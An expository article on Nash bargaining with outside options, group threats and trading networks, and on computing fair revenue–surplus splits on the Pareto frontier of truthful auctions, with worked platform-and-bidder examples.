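Suppose that after a breakdown the sellers would move to the rival platform and earn 30, while the platform would get nothing. If breakdown is the main worry, ρ is small relative to the breakdown rate, the sellers' disagreement payoff is close to 30, and they get about 65. If delay is the main worry, their disagreement payoff is close to zero and they get about 50. If the two rates are equal, it is 15 and they get 57.5. The rival offer therefore adds between 0 and 15 to what the sellers get, depending on how the breakdown rate compares with ρ.

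A useful test is whether the money arrives during the dispute. For wage talks, Binmore and colleagues would set the disagreement payoff at what each side receives during a strike. If sellers' own shops stay open while they argue with the platform, the income from those shops is a disagreement payoff, and subtracting it makes sense. If sellers would have to close their accounts and sign an exclusive contract with a rival, the income from that contract is an outside option, which works as a floor.

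The theory depends on the assumption that a side can leave only after hearing an offer from the other. Binmore and colleagues cite Shaked's finding that the outcome is no longer unique if a side can make an offer, hear it refused and leave at once, as it might over the telephone. In some equilibria the other side believes the claim "this is my final offer", and in others it does not.

The choice between subtraction and the floor is different when a platform uses Nash's rule as a standard of fairness rather than to predict what bargainers will do, because nobody need be threatening to leave. Subtraction lets each side keep what it would have had anyway and splits the rest equally, so it favours whichever side is stronger alone, which may well be the platform. If the platform could earn 60 from its own brand without the sellers, it gets 80 of the 100 under subtraction and 60 under the floor.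 The floor also gives people less reason to exaggerate their outside options, since claiming one below 50 changes nothing.

### What bargainers do in experiments

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two ways of treating an outside option. Pairs made alternating offers over £7, a sum that shrank with delay, and one person in each pair could leave for an outside option of nothing, £2 or £4. Subtraction, which gives that person the value of the option plus half of what remains, predicts payoffs of about £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50. The floor, which gives them half of the £7 unless the option is worth more, predicts about £3.50, £3.50 and £4. The floor did well in comparison with subtraction, which was then the conventional method.

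That supports the strategic theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people just like equal splits and depart from them only when somebody would otherwise leave. When the outside option is nothing or £2, the floor rule and an equal split give about the same figure, so only the £4 case could separate a taste for equality from the floor rule.

A later study, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to move in the predicted direction as the conditions changed.

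In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their disagreement payoffs instead of assigning them. About a quarter of the time, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that subject worse off than no deal. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts. Nash's rule calls for subtracting disagreement payoffs from the total before splitting it, and subjects subtracted too little.

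The floor also did well where no court enforces the deal. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, assume that honest people keep their word but find it a burden to resist the temptation to break it. One of their examples is a hospital that pays to train a doctor, who could then take the new skill to another employer. They tested four models, which differ in whether people subtract their no-deal payoffs and in whether they share out the burden of temptation as well as the money. A version of the floor clearly did best. In that model, people split the money equally, provided that both still gain after allowing for the burden of temptation.

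### When a group can leave

The no-deal payoff to subtract is less obvious when participants could act as a group. Two sellers who could open a joint shop would earn one sum that they could divide in many ways, so neither has a definite payoff of their own.

Vohra and Ray describe a bargaining problem by what everyone can achieve together, what each person gets in a disagreement, and what each smaller group could get by leaving. A group blocks an agreement if it has an alternative that is better for every one of its members. Their theorem states that a solution satisfies their axioms if and only if it maximises

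(x₁ − d₁)^γ₁ × (x₂ − d₂)^γ₂ × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^γₙ

over the agreements that no group blocks. Here each x is a person's payoff, each d is a disagreement payoff, and the γ's are positive weights, which are equal under a symmetry axiom. The formula subtracts individual disagreement payoffs, exactly as Nash's does. Threats by groups only remove agreements from the list, so a threat that does not bind has no effect.

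Suppose the platform and its four sellers share 100 as five equal parties, so each gets 20. If two of the sellers could earn 50 with a joint shop, they would leave, because they get only 40 between them. To keep them, the agreement has to give them 25 each, which leaves 16.7 for each of the others. If the rule instead subtracted 25 for each of the two first, the five parties would divide the remaining 50 equally. The two would then get 35 each and the others 10 each, so the pair would collect 70 when their alternative is worth 50.

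These figures assume that the pair can threaten to leave and divide its 50 in any way. Vohra and Ray also require a breakaway group to divide its money by the same solution. The two sellers would then split their 50 equally, and they would leave only if both gained. Giving one of them 25 is therefore enough to keep the pair from leaving, and the other four parties, including the second seller, get 18.75 each. The solution does not determine which of the two sellers gets 25.

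This requirement matters a great deal for the original platform, which can earn 60 with one seller, 85 with two, 95 with three and 100 with all four. If a breakaway group can threaten any division, no seller can get more than the 5 it adds to the total, so the platform takes 80 and each seller gets 5. If breakaway groups have to divide equally, the platform's best threat is to leave with one seller, which would give them 30 each. The platform then gets 30, and the sellers get 17.5 each. Without any threats, the platform would get 20.

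Vohra and Ray defend the weaker threats partly because the stronger ones can rule out every agreement. Suppose three people can earn 100 together and any two of them can earn 80. If a pair can threaten to split its 80 in any way, every pair must get at least 80, which would take 120 in total. If pairs have to split equally, each member expects 40, and a division of 40, 40 and 20 survives because no pair can make both its members better off. Vohra and Ray prove that, when the payoff is money, some efficient agreement always survives if everyone together earns at least as much as any two separate groups combined. The drawback is that the three people in the example get unequal shares even though they are identical.

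The same option can also be treated differently depending on how one counts the parties. Suppose the four sellers could together earn 90 on a rival platform for as long as they had no deal. If they bargain as one party, the 90 is their individual disagreement payoff, and they get 95 of the 100 available. If they bargain as four of five parties, the 90 is a group threat. They then get 90 if a breakaway group can threaten any division of its earnings. If the group has to divide its earnings equally, giving one seller 22.5 is enough to prevent a breakaway. The other four parties then get 19.375 each, so the sellers' total is about 80.6.

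### The expansion axiom

Most of Vohra and Ray's axioms adapt Nash's to more people and to ties. The new one is the expansion axiom. It applies to a choice between two agreements, x and y, that no group blocks, with all payoffs measured as gains over the individual disagreement payoffs. Suppose the solution includes x, perhaps tied with y, and each person's payoff is then multiplied by a factor greater than 1. The factor may differ between people but is the same in x and y, and the groups' threats don't change. The axiom requires the solution to still include x for at least one choice of factors.

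The condition on expanding payoffs applies only when two agreements tie, and a rule that subtracts group threats can violate it. In Vohra and Ray's example, three people choose between payoffs of (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and the first two could leave together with 6 for one of them and nothing for the other. If a rule values this threat at 1 for each of the two and subtracts it, the products are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 1 × 1 × 4 = 4, so the agreements tie. If every payoff doubles, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72. Every other expansion also favours (2, 2, 4), because subtracting 1 removes a larger share of 2 than of 3, and this disadvantage shrinks as payoffs grow. Under the theorem's formula, the products are 9 and 16, and multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes their ratio.

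Vohra and Ray call the axiom natural and weak, but leave the final judgement to the reader. One could reply that a fixed threat should matter less as everyone's payoffs grow, in which case it seems reasonable for the tie to break.

The Nash solution subtracts each individual's no-deal payoff, d, so that the agreement stays the same when someone shifts the zero of their utility scale, as the axiom of invariance to rescaling requires. A group's threat is a set of possible divisions, and shifting anyone's scale doesn't remove it.

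### Equality as far as people will stay

Vohra and Ray argue that if the subtraction is only a consequence of how utility scales work, it gives little support to the common view that splitting the difference is fair in itself. Under that view, each side sets aside what is already its own and they share the rest. Vohra and Ray suggest a different principle, pragmatic egalitarianism, which makes total payoffs as equal as possible without causing any group to leave.

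The idea comes from Dutta and Ray's 1989 work. To compare two divisions of the same sum, line people up from poorest to richest and add up the shares of the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on. One division is more equal than another if none of these totals is lower and at least one is higher. The constrained egalitarian solution consists of the divisions that cannot be made more equal without some group leaving, where breakaway groups follow the same principle. Vohra and Ray prove that, for money and equal weights, every division their solution picks is also in the constrained egalitarian solution. The platform's 30 and the sellers' 17.5 are an example. The sellers would be better off at 20 each, but the platform and any one seller would then leave together.

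The theorem does not settle the argument about the rival's 30, because a person can have both a disagreement payoff and an outside option. In Vohra and Ray's framework, what a person gets by doing nothing is subtracted, and what they could get by acting, for instance by taking another job, is a further constraint. The outside option is likewise a floor in Binmore and colleagues' theory, and under both approaches the practical question is still which kind of payoff the sellers have.

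### Outside options in a trading network

So far the rival's offer has been a fixed number. In a market with several traders, the offer may change once somebody tries to take it. Rong and Tang define outside options to account for this. Their market is a network in which each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and only linked pairs can trade.

Suppose four traders are in a line. Buyer A can trade only with seller B, B can also trade with buyer C, and C can also trade with seller D. Each trade creates 90, and the total is highest if A trades with B and C trades with D. An older method, from Rochford (1984) and from Cook and Yamagishi (1992), calculates each trader's outside option by assuming that everyone else's payoff stays the same. It gives A 30, B 60, C 60 and D 30. Since C gets 60, B could offer C the same amount and keep 30 from their trade, so B's outside option is 30. A has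 no alternative, so A and B split the remaining 60 equally.

Rong and Tang reply that B could never get the 30. If A and B stopped dealing, B and D would both need to sell to C, the only buyer they could still reach, and competition would drive both sellers' payoffs to zero. B's outside option is therefore zero, and all four traders get 45.

A pair's outside options are credible if they are the two traders' payoffs in some stable outcome of the market that remains when that pair can no longer trade. An outcome is stable if no linked pair could do better by trading with each other. The solution requires the whole outcome to be stable and each trading pair to split its surplus by Nash's formula, using credible outside options. When every trade creates the same surplus, a stable outcome meets these requirements exactly when every pair whose trade is needed to reach the highest total surplus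 splits equally.

The solution is much less definite when no trade is indispensable. If A can also trade with D, the line becomes a square, and any split qualifies if both buyers get the same amount and each seller gets the rest of the surplus from their trade. Rong and Tang prove that there is always a qualifying outcome that gives each participant the midpoint between their best and worst stable payoffs. In the square, that is again 45 each.

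A rival platform's current price list may overstate sellers' outside option, because the rival can offer worse terms if talks fail and many sellers apply to it at once. The split also depends on which side of the market is scarce. With one seller and two buyers, the seller gets the whole surplus of 90. If the seller and one buyer each claimed a credible outside option of zero and split the 90 equally, the other buyer, who has nothing, would offer the seller more. Rong and Tang therefore use outside options in two ways. They subtract them within each pair, and they require stability, which sets a minimum for what each trader gets.

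## Finding which splits an auction can deliver

So far the surplus has been a known sum that the parties could divide however they liked. In an auction, the surplus depends on how much the bidders value the item. Only the bidders know these values, and they won't reveal them if honesty costs them money. Applying Nash's rule to an auction therefore requires first working out which pairs of payoffs the auction's rules can produce.

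Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, start with a seller (here, the platform) who has no use for an item and a buyer known to value it at 2. A price of 1 splits the gain equally. Now suppose the value is private, and the platform knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the platform asks for the value and charges half the answer, the buyer will answer zero. Zero is also the only fixed price at which every buyer buys, and it leaves the platform with nothing. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that a mechanism can have any two of three properties (honest reporting, a fair split and the full gains from trade), but not all three.

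### Truthful mechanisms and their averages

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns bids into a winner and payments. It is truthful if no participant gains by misstating a value. A result called the revelation principle shows that considering only truthful mechanisms doesn't rule out any achievable outcome. If bidders in an auction that isn't truthful have worked out how far to bid below their values, the platform could instead collect the true values, make the same reductions on the bidders' behalf, and reach the same outcome.

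The mechanisms in this section also never leave a bidder worse off on average for taking part, and they never pay bidders. Each one produces two numbers, the platform's average revenue and the buyers' average total surplus. Surplus here is the winner's value minus the payment. The averages are over all the values the bidders might have, so they describe the split before anyone knows a particular auction's outcome. The feasible set is the set of all such pairs. It is convex, as Nash required, because the platform can choose randomly between two mechanisms. The disagreement point is (0, 0) if an unsold item is worthless to the platform.

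### One buyer and a posted price

With a single buyer, the price can't depend on the buyer's report, because the buyer would report whatever made the price lowest. So the only truthful mechanisms are posted prices and random choices among them (Roughgarden, 2016, *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*).

If the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the price is p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p and then gains (1 − p)/2 on average. Expected revenue is therefore p(1 − p), and the buyer's expected surplus is (1 − p)²/2.

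| Price | Revenue | Buyer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Prices from 0 to 0.5 trace the Pareto frontier. Revenue peaks at 0.5, the monopoly price, and any higher price hurts both sides. An equal split of the original surplus of 0.5 would give each side 0.25, but the platform can earn 0.25 only at the monopoly price, which leaves the buyer with 0.125.

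Total surplus shrinks as the price rises because some buyers who value the item go without it. At low prices this loss is small, and a price rise mostly moves money from the buyer to the platform. Near the monopoly price, a rise takes a lot from the buyer and adds almost nothing to revenue. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.01 to revenue and takes 0.055 from the buyer.

For other distributions, one price may not be enough to reach the frontier. Suppose the buyer values the item at 20 with probability 0.1 and at 1 otherwise. A price of 10.5 gives the platform 1.05 and the buyer 0.95 on average. If the platform instead tosses a coin to choose between prices of 20 and 1, the buyer still averages 0.95, but the platform averages 1.5. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* proves that two prices are always enough for a single buyer, and that one is enough when the distribution is regular, a condition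 explained below.

The frontier can also be very lopsided. In an example from Babaioff and colleagues, the value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 up to some maximum, so any price in that range earns the seller 1 on average. If the maximum is 1,000, the average value is about 7.9, but no truthful mechanism earns the seller an average of more than 1.

### Auctions with several bidders

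In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so their best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. The platform can add a reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. The winner then pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. The platform could also ignore the bids and hold a lottery that gives every bidder the same chance of getting the item free.

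*Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) works through the effect of a reserve price with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Without a reserve, average revenue is the average of the lower value, 1/3. With a reserve of 1/2, both values fall below it a quarter of the time, and the platform earns nothing. Half the time exactly one value is above it, and the platform earns 1/2. In the remaining quarter, both are above it, and the platform earns 2/3 on average. Average revenue is therefore 5/12, so the platform gains by sometimes refusing to sell. The buyers' average surplus falls from 1/3 to 1/6, a loss twice as large as the platform's gain.

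Roger Myerson solved the general problem of maximizing a seller's revenue in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). When bidders' values are drawn from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with the monopoly price as its reserve earns the most. That reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, which Riley and Samuelson (1981) called surprising.

A reserve price matters less as the number of bidders grows, because it is less likely to exceed the second-highest bid. With nine bidders whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 0.8 on average and leaves the buyers a total surplus of 0.1. A reserve of 0.5 raises revenue by 0.0002 and lowers the buyers' surplus by 0.0011.

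Reserve prices have raised revenue in field experiments. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, report a substantial increase in online advertising auctions, which Roughgarden says were Yahoo's. In 2008 Yahoo had a reserve of $0.10 for every search term, although the theory called for $0.30 or $0.40 on many of them. Yahoo set the new reserves halfway between the old and the theoretical ones. Revenue rose by several per cent, and the new reserves were especially effective on valuable terms with fewer than six bidders. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports that reserve prices raised a large publisher's display advertising revenue by 35% compared with no reserve.

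### What each sale adds to each side

Finding the whole frontier requires knowing how much a sale to a given bidder contributes to each side. Suppose a hundred buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the platform lowers its posted price from 0.30 to 0.29. One more person buys and pays 0.29, but the 70 people who would have bought anyway each pay 0.01 less. The extra sale therefore changes the platform's revenue by 0.29 − 0.70 = −0.41, and those 70 buyers keep the 0.70.

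When buyers' values are uniform on [0, 1], selling to a buyer with value v adds v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1 to revenue and 1 − v to the buyers' surplus. Economists call 2v − 1 the virtual value, which Hartline describes as the buyer's value less the revenue the seller loses on buyers with higher values. For other distributions, let F(v) be the share of buyers with values below v and f(v) the density of buyers at v. The sale then adds (1 − F(v))/f(v) to the buyers' surplus and v minus that amount to revenue.

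In any truthful auction with any number of bidders, average revenue likewise equals the average virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when nobody wins. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) adds the matching formula for buyers' surplus. The paper studies computer systems in which participants wait or do useless computation instead of paying money. This benefits no one, so only the participants' surplus counts.

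The best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders because the platform should sell to the highest bidder only if that bidder's virtual value, 2v − 1, is positive. This is true whenever v is above 0.5, however many others bid. If the platform could get 0.2 from the unsold item, it would sell only when 2v − 1 is above 0.2, so the reserve would be 0.6.

### A straight frontier for uniform values

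Adding the contribution to revenue and twice the contribution to the buyers' surplus gives

(2v − 1) + 2(1 − v) = 1.

The winner's value cancels, so for uniform values, revenue plus twice the buyers' surplus equals the probability that the platform sells the item. If the platform always sells, the sum is 1, no matter who wins. Because the sum is a probability, no truthful mechanism can raise it above 1.

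In a plain second-price auction with nine bidders, the platform's revenue plus twice the bidders' surplus is 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1. The lottery gives the same total, since 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The frontier is therefore a straight line from (0.8, 0.1) to (0, 0.5), and the platform can reach any point on it by choosing at random between the auction and the lottery. If it picks each half the time, the average result is (0.4, 0.3).

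The platform can also reach that split by limiting the bids. Suppose the nine bidders may bid only 0 or 0.5. Those with values of at least 0.5 bid 0.5, and the platform picks the winner at random from the highest bidders. If two or more bid 0.5, the winner pays 0.5. If only one does, that person pays 0.44, because they could have bid 0 and still had a one-in-nine chance of winning the item free. The limit weakens competition, which benefits the buyers, but the item often goes to someone other than the person who values it most.

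| Mechanism, nine uniform bidders | Revenue | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, reserve 0.5 | 0.8002 | 0.0989 | 0.8991 |
| Plain second-price auction | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only bids of 0 and 0.5 allowed | 0.498 | 0.251 | 0.749 |
| Lottery at price zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain auction creates a total of 0.9, which the two sides cannot split equally, because 0.45 for each gives 0.45 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.35, above the limit of 1. Along the line, the platform loses two units for each unit the buyers gain, and the difference is lost because the item goes to people who value it less. When the platform and its four sellers divided 100, each unit one side gave up went to the other. The next section therefore calculates the Nash point on the auction's frontier separately.

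### Tracing the frontier with a weight on the buyers

*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* finds frontiers for other distributions by maximising revenue plus λ times the buyers' surplus. Raising the weight λ from zero moves the solution along the frontier from the platform's best mechanism to the buyers' best.

With uniform values, a sale to a bidder with value v adds

(2v − 1) + λ(1 − v) = (2 − λ)v − (1 − λ)

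to this objective. When λ is below 1, the expression rises with v and is negative for low values, so the best mechanism is a second-price auction with a reserve of (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). The reserve is 1/2 at λ = 0, 1/3 at λ = 1/2 and zero at λ = 1. From 1 to 2, the expression still rises with v but is never negative, so the plain second-price auction stays best throughout. At exactly 2 it equals 1 for every bidder, which is the straight line.

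Above 2, the expression falls as v rises, so the platform would like to give the item to the bidder who values it least. It can't, because bidders would then understate their values. In a truthful mechanism, a higher value can never lower a bidder's chance of winning. The platform therefore does best with the lottery, which gives everyone the same chance.

The frontier for nine bidders therefore has a corner at the plain auction. Each extra unit of surplus for the buyers costs the platform less than one unit of revenue while it is lowering its reserve, and two units once the reserve reaches zero.

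### How the distribution shapes the frontier

Whether the buyers prefer the lottery or the auction depends on how their values are distributed. In Hartline and Roughgarden's example with two people, the second-price auction leaves them the difference between their values, and the lottery leaves them the average. The lottery is better for them unless one value is more than three times the other. When bidders have similar values, the auction winner pays most of what the item is worth to them.

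Economists describe distributions with the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)). It measures how quickly the remaining buyers drop out as the price rises.

- Under a monotone hazard rate (MHR), the rate never falls as the price goes up. With uniform values, raising the price from 0.50 to 0.51 loses 2% of the remaining buyers, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 loses 10%.
- Under the opposite condition, anti-MHR, the rate never rises. This is typical of markets where a few buyers have very high values.
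- A distribution is regular if the virtual value never falls as v rises. Put differently, as the platform lowers its price to reach more buyers, each additional buyer adds no more to revenue than the one before. The buyer who valued the item at either 1 or 20 breaks this condition, and Roughgarden mentions distributions with two separate peaks as the natural case.

Every MHR distribution is regular, but only some anti-MHR distributions are. The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so it is both MHR and anti-MHR.

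A sale to a bidder with value v adds (1 − F(v))/f(v), the reciprocal of the hazard rate, to the buyers' surplus. If the hazard rate rises with v, a sale to a low-value bidder adds the most, and Hartline and Roughgarden prove that the free lottery is the best mechanism for the buyers. If it falls, a sale to the highest bidder adds the most, and the plain second-price auction is best for them. The calculations below are for nine bidders, and each pair lists average revenue first, then average buyers' surplus.

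| Distribution of values | Class | Plain second-price auction | Free lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | MHR | 0.8, 0.1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Exponential with average 1 | MHR and anti-MHR | 1.83, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x)² | Regular and anti-MHR | 1.70, 2.70 | 0, 1 |

In the exponential row, the buyers get 1 either way, so a platform that held the lottery would give up 1.83 without helping them. With more bidders, the buyers' best payoff shrinks relative to the item's total value, from 1 out of 2.83 with nine bidders to 1 out of about 7.5 with a thousand. Hartline and Roughgarden prove that this share never falls faster than the logarithm of the number of bidders grows.

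### The frontier theorems

Every mechanism on the frontier is an indirect Vickrey auction or a random choice between two of them. Hartline and Roughgarden introduced this type of auction. The platform publishes a list of permitted bids and possibly a reserve, the highest bidder wins, and the platform breaks ties at random. The auction that allowed only bids of 0 and 0.5 is one example. Permitting every bid gives an ordinary second-price auction, and permitting only a bid of zero gives the free lottery.

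*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* proves a separate result for each class.

| Class | Mechanisms on the frontier | What changes as the buyers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regular and anti-MHR | Second-price auctions with a reserve no higher than the monopoly price | The reserve falls |
| Anti-MHR, not regular | Indirect Vickrey auctions with a reserve no higher than the monopoly price | The reserve falls and the list of permitted bids grows |
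| MHR, up to the buyers' surplus in a plain second-price auction | Second-price auctions with a reserve no higher than the monopoly price | The reserve falls |
| MHR, above that surplus | Indirect Vickrey auctions with no reserve | The list of permitted bids shrinks until only the lottery is left |

Auctions limit the bids in two of the classes. When values are anti-MHR but not regular, the limit raises revenue, for much the same reason that two prices earned more than a single price from the buyer with a value of 1 or 20. When values are MHR, it instead leaves buyers more surplus by making them compete less with one another. In that class, the platform never needs both a reserve and a restricted list of bids.

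The second and fourth rows describe the corners of the frontier, the points that no mixture of other feasible points can produce. To reach a point between two corners, the platform chooses at random between their mechanisms, with probabilities it fixes in advance. Uniform values are an extreme case, because the frontier above the plain auction is a single straight line. For other MHR distributions, mixing the plain auction with the lottery generally falls short of the frontier.

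### What the results assume

These theorems cover auctions of one item in which bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If some bidders tend to value the item more than others, or if a high value for one bidder makes high values for the rest more likely, the frontier may differ. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* conjectures that without its conditions on the distribution, frontier mechanisms can be much more complicated.

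The buyers' lowest possible value also has to be zero, although the paper allows a higher minimum and includes such a distribution among its examples. If two bidders' values are always at least 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x², the distribution is regular and anti-MHR, so the plain auction should be the buyers' best mechanism. But their combined expected surplus is 1.33 in the plain auction and 2 in a free lottery.

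The ban on paying bidders rules out some splits. Starting from (0.8, 0.1), a platform could share 0.35 equally among the nine bidders, whatever they bid, and end up at (0.45, 0.45). Honest bidding would still be best, because the rebate doesn't depend on the bid. Along the straight line, the platform gives up two units for each unit the buyers gain through lotteries and restricted bids, but it would give up only one through a rebate. Hartline calls the ban natural, and it makes sense in an open auction, where people with no interest in the item could sign up to collect the money. A platform with a fixed list of verified bidders might reasonably drop it. With one uniform buyer, rebates would not help, because lowering the price always costs the platform less than the buyer gains.

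Finally, the platform must know the distribution. For the Yahoo experiment, the researchers used past bids to estimate one for each of about half a million search terms. A platform without such data can still run the plain auction or the lottery, but it can't predict which point on the frontier a given mixture will reach.

Knowing the distribution matters less when there are many bidders. Roughgarden explains Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's theorem that, for regular distributions, a plain second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the best possible auction without that bidder. It follows that with nine bidders, the plain auction earns at least eight-ninths of the maximum. *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions* (2022) finds that when the seller doesn't know the distribution, the mechanism with the smallest worst-case regret is a second-price auction with a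 random reserve. That regret shrinks as bidders are added if their values are independent, but if the values can be related in any way, it is as large as with a single bidder.

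## Computing the Nash split in an auction

In an auction, Nash's rule picks one point on the frontier of truthful mechanisms. Each point pairs the platform's average revenue, R, with the buyers' average total surplus, S. If an unsold item is worth nothing to the platform, both sides get zero without a deal, so R and S are also their gains from a deal.

There are again two ways to count the parties. The two-sided Nash solution, which *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* introduces as the Cross-Side Nash Solution, maximises R × S. The per-participant Nash solution maximises the product of R and every bidder's average surplus. It has to use averages because all but one of the bidders get nothing in any given auction, so the product of their actual payoffs would always be zero.

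If the values of all n bidders come from the same distribution, the platform can treat the bidders alike, and each expects a surplus of S/n. The per-participant product becomes R × (S/n)ⁿ, which peaks at the same point as R × Sⁿ. Counting each bidder separately therefore gives the participants' side more weight, as it did when the parties divided money. This shortcut fails if some bidders tend to value the item more than others, because the platform can't simply move money between them to even out their gains.

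### One buyer: a price of one quarter

With a single buyer, the two solutions are the same. Suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1. At a price of p, revenue is p(1 − p) and the buyer's surplus is (1 − p)²/2, so the Nash product is

p(1 − p)³ / 2.

The derivative of the Nash product is (1 − p)²(1 − 4p)/2, which is zero at p = 1/4. The buyer accepts that price three times in four. On average, the platform earns 0.1875 and the buyer's surplus is 0.281. Total welfare is 0.469, or 93.75% of the 0.5 that a price of zero would create.

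A small move along the frontier away from a Nash point raises one side's payoff by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Cutting the price from 0.25 to 0.24 lowers the platform's payoff by 2.7% and raises the buyer's surplus by 2.7%.

Babaioff and colleagues point out that the single buyer can also represent a whole population of customers for a digital product, since an extra copy costs nothing to make. At a price of 0.25, 750 of 1,000 customers would buy, so the platform would collect 187.5 and the customers would keep 281.25 in surplus.

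If the platform could get c for the item elsewhere, its gain from a sale is p − c, and the same calculation gives a price of (1 + 3c)/4. This Nash price is a quarter of the way from c to the buyer's highest possible value, whereas the monopoly price is halfway. With c = 0.2, the Nash price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.6.

### Nine bidders

With nine bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the plain second-price auction gives the platform 0.8 and the bidders 0.1, and the free lottery gives them 0 and 0.5. Every point on the straight line between the two satisfies R + 2S = 1. The product of R and 2S, two numbers with a fixed sum, is largest when they are equal. The two-sided solution is therefore

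R = 0.5 and S = 0.25.

The per-participant solution maximises R × (2S)⁹ on the same line, since the factor 2⁹ makes no difference. A product of this kind peaks when the sum is divided in proportion to the exponents, so R is one-tenth and 2S is nine-tenths:

R = 0.1 and S = 0.45.

Each bidder then expects 0.05. The maximum possible welfare is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine values. The two-sided solution yields welfare of 0.75, or 83% of the maximum, and the per-participant solution yields 0.55, or 61%.

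The choice of rule therefore changes the total as well as the split, unlike in the example with four sellers. The number of bidders also matters. Repeating the calculation for uniform values gives these payoffs, with the platform's listed first.

| Bidders | Plain second-price auction | Two-sided solution | Per-participant solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.1875, 0.281 | 0.1875, 0.281 |
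| 2 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.495 |

Under the two-sided solution, the platform's payoff rises with the number of bidders up to three. After that, the platform gets 0.5 however many people bid, so it has no financial reason to advertise its auctions. The per-participant solution is worse, because the platform's revenue falls with every bidder after the second and it would earn more by turning people away.

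### Running the solution

To implement the two-sided solution, the platform runs the second-price auction with probability 62.5% and the free lottery with probability 37.5%. Average revenue is then 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the bidders' surplus is 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the per-participant solution, the probabilities are 12.5% and 87.5%.

Honest bidding remains the best strategy because a bid has its usual effect if the draw selects the auction and no effect if it selects the lottery. Bidders therefore don't need to know in advance which one they are in. The platform must fix the odds before it sees the bids. Otherwise it would hold the lottery whenever the second-highest bid was low, and the averages above would no longer apply.

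A platform that sells thousands of advertising slots a day would earn close to the average revenue, but the owner of a single painting would face a 37.5% chance of giving it away. Allowing the nine bidders to bid only 0 or t avoids most of that risk. Average revenue is then t − t⁹, and the payoffs still lie on the line R + 2S = 1. Setting t at 0.502 gives R = 0.5 and S = 0.25, and the winner pays 0.502 in about 98% of auctions. Setting t at 0.1 gives the per-participant solution, which is little more than a lottery whose winner pays 0.1.

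The two methods give the same averages but treat the bidders differently. When the platform mixes the auction with the lottery, the bidder who values the item most wins two-thirds of the time. With bids of 0 and 0.502, that bidder wins only about a quarter of the time, because on average four or five bidders make the higher bid and the platform chooses among them at random. But a bidder with a value below 0.502 never wins when another bidder's value is above 0.502.

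If the platform could pay the bidders equal rebates, it would always run the plain auction, and the two sides could divide the full 0.9. The two-sided solution would then give each side 0.45, and the per-participant solution would give each of the ten parties 0.09. In the two-sided case, the bidders' total would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, but the platform's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, so a platform committed to Nash's rule is slightly better off if rebates are impossible.

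### Would a platform accept it?

A platform that currently runs plain auctions would lose three-eighths of its revenue by adopting the two-sided solution and seven-eighths by adopting the per-participant one. The bidders would gain only half of what the platform lost.

*Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* gives a commercial reason for a platform to leave buyers more of the surplus. On advertising exchanges and similar markets, buyers who get almost nothing may stop coming. By the figures above, the platform would need to auction 1.6 times as many items to make up for the revenue it loses under the two-sided solution, and eight times as many under the per-participant one. Extra bidders for the same items would not help, since the platform's revenue per item does not rise with their number. Without a commercial reason, such a rule would probably come from a regulator or a court. Babaioff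 and colleagues raise this possibility for a monopolist who could otherwise choose any mechanism.

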